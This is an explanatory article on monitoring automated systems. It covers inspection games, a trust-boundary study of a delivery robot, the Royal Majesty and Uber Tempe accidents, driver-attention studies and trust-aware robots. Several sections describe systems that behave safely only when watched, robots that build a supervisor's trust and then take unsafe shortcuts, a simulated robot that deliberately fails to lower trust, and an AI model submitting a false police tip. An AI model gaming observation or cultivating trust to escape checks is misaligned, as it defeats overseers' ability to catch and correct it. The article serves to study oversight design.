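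Anthropic ran its own automated check on the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and it blocked 89% of them, at about the same rate however long the session had lasted. Data from real sessions also favor automation. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work. In Yan's experiment, by contrast, an automated reviewer let through about 46% of the excessive actions, slightly more than people who judged each action themselves.

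Developers still have to decide whether to review what the automated check approves. Reading all of it would add little if they did no better than the testers, who caught only 6 of the 116 planted commands that the check missed. Using both would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises developers to review the agent's actions themselves, which is reasonable if they read a few important actions closely instead of clicking through hundreds.

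A supervisor who reviews only the actions the checker blocks will learn about its false alarms but not its misses. To find misses, she has to review actions it allowed, which takes a lot of reading if dangerous commands are rare. Even if she inspected all 713 approved actions in the Codex example and found nothing wrong, the upper bound on the share of harmful approvals would still be about 1 in 240. Planting dangerous commands is a quicker way to estimate the checker's miss rate, but it measures only the kinds of danger somebody thought to plant.

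## Monitoring a system that responds to being watched

A good record can mislead a supervisor if the system takes shortcuts only when nobody is watching. Suppose she watches the delivery robot 100 times, and each time it carries the coffee and the parcel on separate trips. The upper bound on its rate of unsafe deliveries is then about 3%, but only for deliveries she watches. Her record would be the same if the robot put both items on one tray every time she looked away.

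Watching changes what the robot does, so choosing at random which deliveries to watch doesn't solve this problem. The supervisor would need evidence from deliveries the robot treated as unwatched, such as the condition of the parcels when they arrive.

A robot can behave like this without any ill will. *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2019) points out that the robot may serve several supervisors with different safety requirements, or belong to a rental company with other aims. If the single tray saves effort and some supervisors accept it, a robot designed to minimise effort will use it whenever it can do so without being stopped.

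### The inspection game

Game theorists study this kind of conflict as the inspection game. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) describe a simple version with a citizen and an inspector. The citizen gains g from a crime but pays a larger penalty, F, if the inspector is checking. Each inspection costs the inspector k, and catching a crime earns a larger reward, r.

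Neither side can settle on a pure strategy, one that does the same thing every time. If the inspector always checks, the citizen obeys the law, so the inspector has no reason to keep checking. Once the inspector stops, the citizen gains by breaking the law, and the inspector has a reason to check again. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy while the other keeps the same one. The only equilibrium in this game is mixed, meaning that both sides choose at random.

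The inspector checks with probability g/F, which leaves the citizen indifferent between offending and obeying. The citizen offends with probability k/r, which leaves the inspector indifferent between checking and not checking. Because k/r is another form of the break-even failure rate, a system that plays the game well will misbehave just often enough to make monitoring it barely worthwhile.

Each side's behaviour therefore depends on the other's payoffs. If a crime gains the offender 30 and the penalty is 100, the inspector checks 30% of the time. Doubling the penalty halves the rate of inspection but leaves the rate of crime unchanged. The political scientist George Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of asking only how likely a failure is, as if the other side's behaviour were fixed.

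Ishikawa and Fontanari also model large populations in which people copy others who are doing better. Crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles around the equilibrium. When crime becomes rare, inspectors stop checking, and crime rises again. In small populations, chance eventually ends the cycle, and a high penalty makes it more likely that crime dies out. A supervisor who relaxes after every good month could go through a similar cycle with a single robot, although the model describes populations, not pairs.

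Inspections can also miss violations, as in the game that *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) analyses. If an inspection catches a violation with probability d, the inspector has to check with probability g/(d × F) to deter it. Poor detection therefore means the supervisor has to watch more to get the same deterrent effect, whereas it would be a reason to watch less if the system ignored observation. If d × F is less than g, even constant watching won't deter the system.

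### Two plans and three ways to supervise

The delivery study is based on a more detailed game of this kind, later published in a journal as *A Game-Theoretic Model of Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2025). The robot has a safe plan that every supervisor would accept and a risky plan that only some would. The supervisor can check the plan before the robot sets off, watch the delivery, or do neither. If she sees a plan she considers unsafe, she stops it.

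The table gives the costs for a supervisor who objects to the single tray.

| | She checks the plan | She watches the delivery | She does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's cost, separate trips | 17.80 | 17.80 | 17.80 |
| Robot's cost, single tray | 23.54 | 26.54 | 13.54 |
| Supervisor's cost, separate trips | 0.95 | 8.00 | 0 |
| Supervisor's cost, single tray | 1.835 | 9.50 | 20 |

The robot receives penalties for planning and movement, plus a penalty of 20 if the supervisor stops the delivery. Its total penalty is 3 higher if the supervisor stops it on the way than if the supervisor refuses the plan, because it has already made part of the trip.

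If the supervisor never checks the plan, the robot does better with the single tray, at a cost of 13.54 instead of 17.80. Checking would then reduce her cost from 20 to 1.835. But if she always checks, the robot does better with separate trips, and she could save 0.95 by not checking, which would make the single tray better for the robot again.

The game has a mixed equilibrium in which the supervisor checks about 43% of plans and the robot uses the single tray about one time in 20. Zahedi and colleagues reject this as a solution because the robot would still sometimes choose the risky plan. They look instead for the least monitoring that makes the safe plan better for the robot than the risky one. They call this minimum the trust boundary because their model defines trust as the supervisor's choice to leave the robot unobserved, rather than as the attitude that questionnaires measure.

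### Working out the trust boundary

Let qN be the probability that the supervisor does not watch at all and qE the probability that she watches the delivery. She checks the plan the rest of the time, with probability 1 − qN − qE. The robot keeps to the safe plan if its cost is lower than the average cost of the risky one:

17.80 < 23.54 × (1 − qN − qE) + 26.54 × qE + 13.54 × qN.

Collecting the terms gives

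10qN − 3qE < 5.74.

If she only checks plans, qE is zero and qN has to be below 0.574, so she must check about 43% of them. If she only watches deliveries, she must watch about 33%. The second figure is lower because the robot loses more when she stops it on the way.

Plan checks still cost her much less. Checking 43% of plans costs about 0.4 per delivery on average, while watching 33% of deliveries costs about 2.6. Mixing the two costs more than plan checks alone.

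These percentages depend heavily on the penalty of 20, which the researchers set at double the robot's cost of carrying out the risky plan. With a penalty of 40, checking about 14% of plans would be enough. With a penalty of 10, the robot's cost for a refused plan would be only 13.54, still less than for the safe plan, so it would propose the single tray every time, even to a supervisor who read and refused every plan.

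A designer who can set the penalty can therefore save the supervisor a lot of work, though it may be simpler for the designer to forbid the single tray. The schedule is most useful to a supervisor who can't change the robot, for example because she rents it.

### Can people find the right amount?

The researchers tested whether people could find this amount of monitoring by themselves. In the first experiment, 32 students divided an hour between watching the robot and grading papers, and they could have calculated the amount from the payoffs on their screens. They earned a dollar for each paper graded, up to 200 in the hour, and were fined 200 dollars if they watched too little and the robot used the single tray. No real money was at stake. To simplify the task, the researchers combined checking the plan and watching the delivery into one activity, which required at least 19.6 minutes.

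In the first round, only five students came close to the best answer, and most of the others watched longer than they needed to. The students saw their earnings after each round, and their choices moved away from the extremes. By the last two rounds, few watched for less than a quarter of the hour or more than three-quarters.

Choices in the final round still differed from the best one by more than chance would explain (p = 0.0052). Zahedi reports that after four rounds, roughly 45% of the students had not come within three minutes of the best choice. Fifteen students earned well on average but kept trying less watching, and sometimes lost a lot when they went too far. This was harmless in a game, but a supervisor who experiments this way at work learns how little watching is safe by causing an unsafe delivery.

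The second experiment tested whether a recommendation helps. Twenty-six students supervised a simulated delivery in seven rounds. The safe plan took 29 steps, and students could stop watching at any step and label images for the rest of the round. Labelling for the whole round earned 200 points, and starting later earned proportionally less. If they watched too little, the robot could use the single tray, and they would lose 200 points. The robot could do so again in the next round. Students received $5, plus 60 cents for every 100 points.

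Half the students learned that ten steps were enough to ensure safe behaviour, though they were free to ignore this advice. The two groups watched for different amounts of time on average over the seven rounds (p = 0.0145). In the last round, students without the advice still differed significantly from the ten-step optimum (p = 0.004), while those with it did not (p = 0.279). The t values of 1.71 and 1.78 printed beside these results in Zahedi's dissertation appear to be the cutoffs for significance at the 5% level, so the p-values are a better guide.

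A separate test found that the advised group's average in the last round was within 2.5 steps of the optimum. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.3 to 2.4 steps, so the average was about 10.6 steps. If the researchers calculated the interval in the usual way, its width implies that some of the 13 students watched for fewer than ten steps.

An average close to ten doesn't necessarily mean the students did well, because watching too little lowers the score far more than watching too much. A student who watched ten steps in a round and kept the robot on the safe plan earned 131 points. One who watched eleven earned 124, and one who watched nine lost 62. Someone who isn't sure of the minimum should therefore watch a little more than they calculate is necessary, and some of the students who seemed to watch too much may have been sensibly cautious. Recommending twelve steps would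 have lowered the students' scores by about 14 points a round but protected them from small mistakes.

The experiment shows that people largely follow a recommended schedule, but it doesn't test whether the schedule would control a real robot, because the software was set up to behave safely if students watched for long enough. The game also treats watching one delivery in three, chosen at random, as equivalent to watching the first third of every delivery. These are very different for a real robot, because if it loads the second item after the tenth step, a supervisor who always leaves after ten steps will never see the single tray.

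### Keeping to the schedule

Suppose the schedule works and the robot makes separate trips every time. Each plan the supervisor reads is then safe, and she could have saved 0.95 by not reading it. Under the break-even rule for an indifferent system, a failure rate this low would be a reason to stop monitoring. But if she stops, and the robot's choices respond to the change, it will go back to the single tray. A thousand safe deliveries under the schedule are good evidence that the schedule works, but not that it has become unnecessary.

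The supervisor therefore has to commit to checking even when each check seems pointless. Mathematicians have studied the advantage of committing in inspection games, where they call it inspector leadership. Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that an inspector who commits to the same random schedule she would have used in equilibrium can do better than one who doesn't commit. The other side then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain, instead of breaking them some of the time.

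In the delivery example, the supervisor's average cost falls from about 1.0 to about 0.4 per delivery if she can commit to a checking rate. Without commitment, she checks 43% of plans and the robot uses the single tray one time in 20. If she commits to a rate just above 43%, the robot always uses the safe plan. She does almost the same amount of checking in both cases, so the saving comes from preventing unsafe deliveries.

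She may not keep a promise to herself, especially when other work is waiting. Her employer could have a program pick deliveries at random and hold the robot until she has read its plan. The employer should also judge her by whether she makes the scheduled checks. If it judged her by how many unsafe plans she caught, she would look idle when the schedule was working.

A fixed quota of checks causes a different problem if the system can count them. In von Stengel's game, an inspector has fewer inspections than periods, and the other side sees each inspection. If there is one inspection for four shifts and the penalty equals the gain from an undetected violation, the inspector in equilibrium uses it on the first shift with probability 1/5. If it is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 on the second shift, 1/3 on the third and 1 on the fourth.

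Once an inspector has used her only inspection, the other side can break the rules on every remaining shift. A supervisor who makes exactly four checks a day and finishes them by lunchtime leaves the robot free to break the rules all afternoon. She can avoid this by deciding at random whether to check each delivery, although she will then make more checks on some days than on others.

### What the robot knows

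The schedule affects the robot's choices only if the robot has a reasonably accurate estimate of how often the supervisor checks. If she checks 45% of plans but the robot's software estimates 30%, it will rate the single tray as the better option and the robot will use it. The robot may correct the estimate after she refuses some plans, but the schedule was supposed to prevent those refusals. She should therefore give the robot the correct rate in advance, if its software can use it.

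The supervisor should not reveal which deliveries she is going to check. A robot that can tell when a camera is on can make separate trips on those deliveries and use the single tray on all the others. Her records would then show only separate trips, and raising the checking rate from 43% to 90% would protect only the additional deliveries she watched. The schedule can deter the robot from using the single tray only if the robot has to choose its plan before it can tell whether she will look.

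Plan checks meet this condition in the model because the robot submits a plan without knowing whether anyone will read it. If the robot could show the supervisor one plan and carry out another, reading plans would deter nothing, and she would have to watch deliveries at more than six times the cost.

The robot may also be unsure whether its supervisor objects to the single tray. In the example, half of possible supervisors would accept it, but Zahedi and colleagues calculate the boundary only for one who wouldn't. If the robot thinks both kinds of supervisor are equally likely, it will expect a check to lead to a penalty only half as often. The supervisor would then have to check about 85% of plans or watch about 66% of deliveries, twice as many as before. If she told the robot that she would refuse a single tray, the figures would return to 43% and 33%. The robot might also infer her objection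 from the schedule, since a supervisor who accepted both plans would have no reason to check.

### A robot that plans ahead

The game covers a single delivery. Over many deliveries, a robot could behave safely until the supervisor stopped watching, then take the shortcut only when it gained the most from it. Zahedi and colleagues raise this possibility as a problem for future research. In the delivery example, making separate trips leaves the robot 4.26 worse off than using a single tray unobserved. If 20 safe deliveries persuaded the supervisor to stop checking, the robot would be about 85 worse off, and any later shortcut that saved more than that would give it an overall gain.

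Later work in Zahedi's dissertation describes a robot that deliberately reasons in this way. While trust is low, it can follow plans its supervisor expects, and once it has built trust, it can use that trust to follow plans that are more efficient for it. This can benefit both sides if the more efficient plans are merely unfamiliar, but if they are unsafe, the supervisor's growing trust allows the harm.

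A supervisor can protect herself by basing the rate of checks on what the robot would gain from a shortcut rather than on how well it has behaved so far. If the corridor were longer and the single tray saved the robot twice as much, but the penalty stayed the same, she would have to check about 85% of plans instead of 43%. In von Stengel's game, the inspector does not have to inspect more when a violation is worth more, because the penalty rises in proportion to the gain. A supervisor who can make penalties rise this way can check all deliveries at the same rate.

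### When one unsafe delivery is too many

Random checks prevent unsafe deliveries by deterring the robot, so they fail if it miscalculates or doesn't respond to penalties. The 43% schedule leaves 57% of plans unread. If the robot still used the single tray on one delivery in 100, about one delivery in 174 would be unsafe and unchecked.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an unsafe delivery does. At 20 units, as in the example, the average loss from these deliveries would be 0.11 units per trip. Reading every plan adds 0.55 units of loss compared with the schedule, so random checks would still be the better choice. If an unsafe delivery did 2,000 units of harm, the average loss would be about 11.5 units, and she should read every plan.

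Reading every plan also has the advantage of not depending on what the robot knows or how it weighs penalties. The supervisor can block an unsafe plan whether or not the robot expected her to, but she can still overlook one. If even one unsafe delivery is intolerable, the company should make the risky plan impossible, for example by giving the robot a tray that holds only one item.

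## What monitoring lapses do to safety and team performance

A monitoring lapse is a period when a supervisor is not watching a system she is supposed to monitor, either because she chose to do something else or because her attention failed. A lapse causes harm only if the system fails during it and nothing else stops the failure. Reliable systems seldom fail, so most lapses do no harm, and the supervisor gets no sign that she took a risk.

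Suppose a partly automated car needs its driver's help once every 500 hours, and the driver is too distracted to help 5% of the time. If her distraction is unrelated to when the car needs help, she will fail to help once every 10,000 hours on average. At 300 hours of driving a year, that is once every 33 years, so she could keep the habit for decades and think it safe. A million drivers with the same habit would fail to help 30,000 times a year.

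Accident reports cover only the lapses that ended badly, so they cannot show how dangerous lapses usually are. But investigators reconstruct what a supervisor could have seen and what her employer knew, which hardly anyone records when a lapse does no harm.

### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The accident injured nobody but cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the voyage.

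According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot could not detect the switch and no longer corrected for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west.

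The officers had about 33 and a half hours to notice that the receiver had lost the satellite signal. The receiver chirped for one second when this happened, and from then on its small screen showed the letters SOL and DR, meaning that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. The officers knew what the letters meant and read the ship's position from the same screen every hour to plot it on a chart, but none of them noticed the letters.

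They could also have compared the GPS with Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system that was apparently working throughout the voyage. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, the error grew by about half a mile an hour. The navigator expected the two systems to agree within a mile near Bermuda, so a comparison should have revealed a problem within a few hours. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 5 and 6 p.m. on the last day and found a difference of about a mile. By then the ship was probably about 14 miles off course. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

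In the last four hours, there were also signs outside the ship. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but sunset glare kept him from confirming it by eye. The target was probably another buoy, about 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer took over at 8 p.m. About half an hour later, lookouts reported a yellow light and then red lights on Nantucket that ships in the lanes normally can't see. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. Shortly before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and the second officer again did nothing.

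Until that evening, the officers' main failing was relying on a single source rather than looking too rarely. The chart, the radar map and the hourly fixes all used the same GPS position, so each appeared to confirm the others. The alarm that was supposed to reveal a bad GPS position compared it with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and heading, the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound. Plotting the position every ten minutes would have meant more work for the officers and still given them almost no chance of detecting the error.

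The ship's record had encouraged this. The GPS had worked well for about three and a half years, and its earlier failures had usually lasted a few minutes, made the radar map jump about and set off the alarm. The officers had good reason to think the GPS was reliable, but had also learned to expect its failures to be obvious. They had never experienced one without an alarm, so they took the lack of an alarm as evidence that all was well.

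Majesty Cruise Line, the ship's owner, required officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes, but it did not say how or require them to compare the two systems. New officers learned the equipment during a few weeks on the job, without an exam, and the company had not bought the manufacturer's training course. The manufacturer's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a faultless system. The crew had also left the depth alarm at its harbour setting of zero. At the usual setting of 3 metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

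Comparing the two systems properly would have cost little. If each comparison takes two minutes, hourly checks over a 41-hour voyage take 82 minutes. At $50 an hour, that is about $70 of an officer's time, which is worthwhile if the checks prevent a $7 million accident more than once in 100,000 voyages.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard once a collision was unavoidable, and relied on the human operator in the driver's seat to deal with emergencies.

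The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the operator had a clear line of sight to the pedestrian, Herzberg, for the 5.6 seconds before the impact, starting at a distance of about 350 feet. At the car's speed of 45 mph, a driver who takes two seconds to react and brakes firmly on a dry road can stop in about 230 feet. The operator could have looked away for a second and a half of that time and still stopped before reaching Herzberg. She was looking down towards her phone until about one second before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

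The operator's streaming account had been playing a television show since 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road. A vigilance decrement is a poor explanation for her inattention, because the source of distraction was there from the start of the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction around the time of the crash.

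The Uber operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. Even if none of those runs had needed her help, the failure rate could plausibly have been as high as about 4% per run, far too high for a failure that can kill someone. The runs may still have felt like ample experience. Nobody knows whether she had also watched her phone on earlier trips, because the NTSB found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed video of her driving. A few months earlier, Uber had given her a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which it could judge without checking where she looked.

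Uber had reason to suspect that operators were using their phones. It prohibited phone use and had a camera facing each operator, but managers rarely checked the videos, usually only after somebody reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. They dismissed nine and retrained the others. Because managers checked so rarely, the true number of offenders was probably higher.

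In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as GM's subsidiary Cruise, used two. Uber's second operator had mainly recorded events on a laptop, and the company reasoned that with a simpler tablet, one person could do both jobs. The change let Uber run more cars, but it also removed a colleague who might have seen the pedestrian or objected to the phone.

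Uber's software also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever it was driving, because the two systems could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but it suggests that the lapse might not have been fatal if Volvo's braking had been left on.

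After the crash, Uber returned to two operators and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. The operator now gets a response to a lapse even if the car didn't need her at that moment. Previously, an operator who watched television without incident would probably have heard nothing about it.

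### A false tip to the police

A lapse in monitoring can last much longer with software than with a car, because it may have no visible effect. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay that the police called unacceptable.

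Anthropic disclosed the case in an investigation of its own evaluations and internal use, so the company was responsible for monitoring the model. The two-month figure covers both detection and reporting, so it can't be used to tell how long the tip went unnoticed. It also doesn't show whether anyone was assigned to watch that run. The harm was limited because the police website marked the tip as spam, not because of Anthropic's supervision.

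Anthropic called the overall impact of such incidents minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is more dependable than asking people to read more logs, because a model without internet access can't submit a tip when nobody is monitoring it. Developers whose agents need the internet to do their work can't use this remedy.

### What drivers do over weeks of use

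Many cars on sale can steer and control their own speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Field studies record what drivers do in these cars on ordinary trips, most of which end without an accident.

Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, examined 290 occasions on which drivers switched off Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Drivers looked less at the road, and more at things unrelated to driving, before they switched it off than afterwards. Part of the difference may come from when they chose to take over. A driver who takes over because of a complicated junction has more reason to look at the road than she had a minute earlier.

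Studies that follow the same drivers for longer avoid some of this problem. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, published two studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab, each lasting a month. In one, people driving Volvos were more likely to use their phones, eat or do something else when a system called Pilot Assist was on than when they drove unaided, and they generally did so more as they got used to the system.

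Drivers may not feel that they are paying less attention. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) cites research in which drivers using partial automation did more secondary activities over time, according to both measurements and their own reports. The same drivers reported that they trusted the system more and focused more on the road when it was on. They may have been right some of the time, since a driver who doesn't have to steer can look further ahead. But the extra activities must also have taken some of their attention.

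Carmakers try to limit lapses with attention alerts. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, compared seven carmakers' systems from around 2017. Most judged attention by the driver's steering or touch on the wheel, and only Cadillac used a driver-facing camera. Tesla's alerts escalated furthest. The car beeped about 15 seconds after a first written message, and at 30 seconds it locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the drive.

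In the second study from 2024, fourteen people who were new to Autopilot drove more than 12,000 miles with it and triggered 3,858 such alerts, or about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, which mostly kept the alerts from escalating. With experience, they let fewer alerts escalate but also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after an alert ended.

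The alerts got drivers to put their hands back on the wheel, which is what the system measured. But a driver can nudge the wheel without looking up from her phone, and these drivers apparently learned what they had to do to stop the alerts. An alert based on where the driver is looking is harder to satisfy without paying attention, although a driver can still look at the road while thinking about something else.

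Alerts based on poor measures of attention can also penalise attentive drivers. Nordhoff interviewed 103 Tesla users, some of whom said that the automation had switched itself off while they were supervising it. A driver who often gets such false alarms has less reason to treat the next alert as a sign of inattention.

These studies do not show how many crashes the lapses caused. Serious crashes are so rare that 14 drivers and 12,000 miles provide almost no evidence about them. To find out whether an alert improves safety, researchers would need data from very large fleets, or an experiment that measures how many hazards drivers notice with and without the alert.

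### Routine gains and losses when automation fails

Drivers who do other things while the car steers get some benefit from the automation. People in most human-machine teams benefit in the same way, so the harm from monitoring lapses has to be weighed against what they gain by watching less.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, teams did better on routine work, and people's workload tended to fall. But people understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation went from helping people interpret information to choosing what to do.

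The best degree of automation depends on how often the automation fails, so the analysis does not establish one. Suppose a higher degree of automation gains one unit on every task that goes well and loses an extra 50 units when it fails. The gains and losses balance when it fails once in 51 tasks. If it fails once in 200 tasks, the team does better with more automation even though each failure does more damage. A study that measures only routine performance would miss the losses, and measuring only failures would make nearly all automation look like a bad idea.

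People can also perform worse without visibly doing less. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked, and they could see that it was usually right. The robot missed five defects. People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these, while people working alone found 4.2.

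Both groups inspected almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time, and rated their effort as high. The researchers suggest that people working with the robot looked less attentively, a form of social loafing (the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task). A manager who recorded only inspection times would not have noticed the difference. In the Berlin experiments, the students who opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis were similarly hard to distinguish from careful ones.

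A human-robot team can still outperform a person working alone, even if the person pays less attention. In this experiment, people missed 16% of the five defects when working alone and 34% when inspecting after the robot. If those rates apply to defects in general, the team misses fewer than a lone inspector as long as the robot catches more than about 53% of them. With a robot that catches 90%, the team would miss 3.4%.

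A company that assumed its inspectors would stay as attentive as before would expect the team to miss only 1.6%, less than half the true figure. A company can make the same underestimate whenever it adds a second check and multiplies the two error rates as if they were independent. This includes putting two human operators in a test car, if each relies on the other to watch the road.

### A robot that manages its supervisor's trust

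Some researchers have designed robots to reduce unnecessary supervision. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that clears a table with a person's help. The robot uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for planning a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part here is the person's trust, which the robot estimates from its own successes and failures and from how often the person steps in.

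The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for something, the person can let it continue or pick the object up herself. The researchers assigned points to each outcome, and the points determine when she should step in.

| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot clears the object | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot drops the object | 0 | −4 | −9 |
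| Person picks it up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure rate above which she should step in | None | 33% | 25% |

An online experiment with 201 people compared two robots that cleared bottles, a can and a glass. The robot that did not account for people's trust reached for the glass first, because it was worth the most points, and people often stopped it. The trust-aware robot cleared the bottles first and left the glass until last. It earned significantly more points, and people stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can. An experiment with a real robot and 20 people gave a similar result.

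Participants watched the robot's attempts in both conditions, so the drop was in intervention, not monitoring. The robot never failed in these experiments, so every intervention lost points, and anything that made people step in less would have improved the team's score. The result therefore cannot show whether people stepped in less only when it was safe, which matters because three successes with sealed bottles are weak evidence that a robot can lift a wine glass.

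When the researchers assumed that the robot would drop the glass 90% of the time, letting it try lost an average of 7.8 points instead of gaining any, so the robot did better if the person took over. In simulations, the robot learned to reach for the can first to gauge the person's trust. If the person didn't intervene, it deliberately dropped the bottles to lower that trust before reaching for the glass. This strategy scored an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust.

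The simulation is good evidence that more trust can make a team perform worse. Having the robot fail on purpose is a poor way to correct excess trust, though, because it misleads people about what the robot can do. A person who saw the robot drop three bottles would conclude that it was bad at handling bottles and might waste time helping with them later. Chen and colleagues chose this method partly because their robot arm could not speak. A designer who can add a warning light for the wine glass should do that instead.

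### When the robot knows better

In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to monitoring. Their robot has a more accurate map than its supervisor, so its best route can look wrong to her. Like the robot in Zahedi's dissertation, it does what she expects until she trusts it, then switches to its best route.

With the trust-aware robot, the team's total cost over ten rounds reportedly averaged 156 units, compared with 3,170 for a robot that always took the expected route. The total adds the cost of the robot's routes to the minutes people spent watching, at about three minutes per round.

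Less monitoring can explain almost none of this difference, because watching all ten rounds would add only 30 units. The gap comes mainly from one task, which the robot received when trust was at its highest level. On that task, the expected route added 500 units per round and the robot's own route added 19. Six rounds on the expected route come to 3,000 units, nearly the whole average for the robot that always took it. On another task, the two routes added 17 and 8 units. If the routes on the 500-unit task had also differed by 9 units, the robot's own route would have saved 54 units over six rounds instead of 2,886.

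If these costs are correct, the printed standard deviation for the expensive condition, 4,045, must also be wrong. Ten rounds could cost at most about 5,030 units, so with an average of 3,170 the standard deviation could not exceed about 2,500. The direction of the result is still plausible, because a route that costs 500 is much worse than one that costs 19.

The researchers excluded anyone who watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, reasoning that these people had not seen enough of its behaviour. That is reasonable for a study of how people react to what they see, but it removes the people who monitored least, whose behaviour matters most for judging what happens when supervisors stop watching. The degrees of freedom in the comparison between the two robots imply that only 28 of the 42 people assigned to them remained.

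The model also assumes that the robot's map is correct, so any route the robot completes reaches the goal. A supervisor who watches can then only lose time or stop a plan that would have worked, and trust that keeps her from watching always helps. But if the map is wrong, she may be the only person who could have noticed, and the robot's behavior in earlier rounds has given her reasons not to watch.

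Suppose the expected route is always safe, and a wrong map leads to 1,000 units of damage that a watching supervisor would have prevented. An unwatched shortcut that saves 9 units of travel and 3 of monitoring is worthwhile only if the map is wrong in less than 1.2% of rounds. If the shortcut saves 481 units of travel instead, that threshold rises to about 48%. Whether the same drop in monitoring is sensible or reckless therefore depends on the task.

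The team could also get most of the saving without reducing supervision. In the task where the expected route was slow, the delay came from rubble that was missing from the supervisor's map. If the robot told her about the rubble, she could watch it take the faster route without stopping it. This would take three minutes. The model allows for such explanations, but the experiment did not test them.

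Zahedi, Verma and colleagues acknowledge that a robot should not build complete trust when its model may be wrong. They suggest giving the robot a large penalty for failures that happen while nobody is watching. This would help if the robot had a good estimate of how often its map was wrong. A robot that underestimated its errors would still encourage its supervisor to stop watching, and she would then be less likely to discover the mistake.
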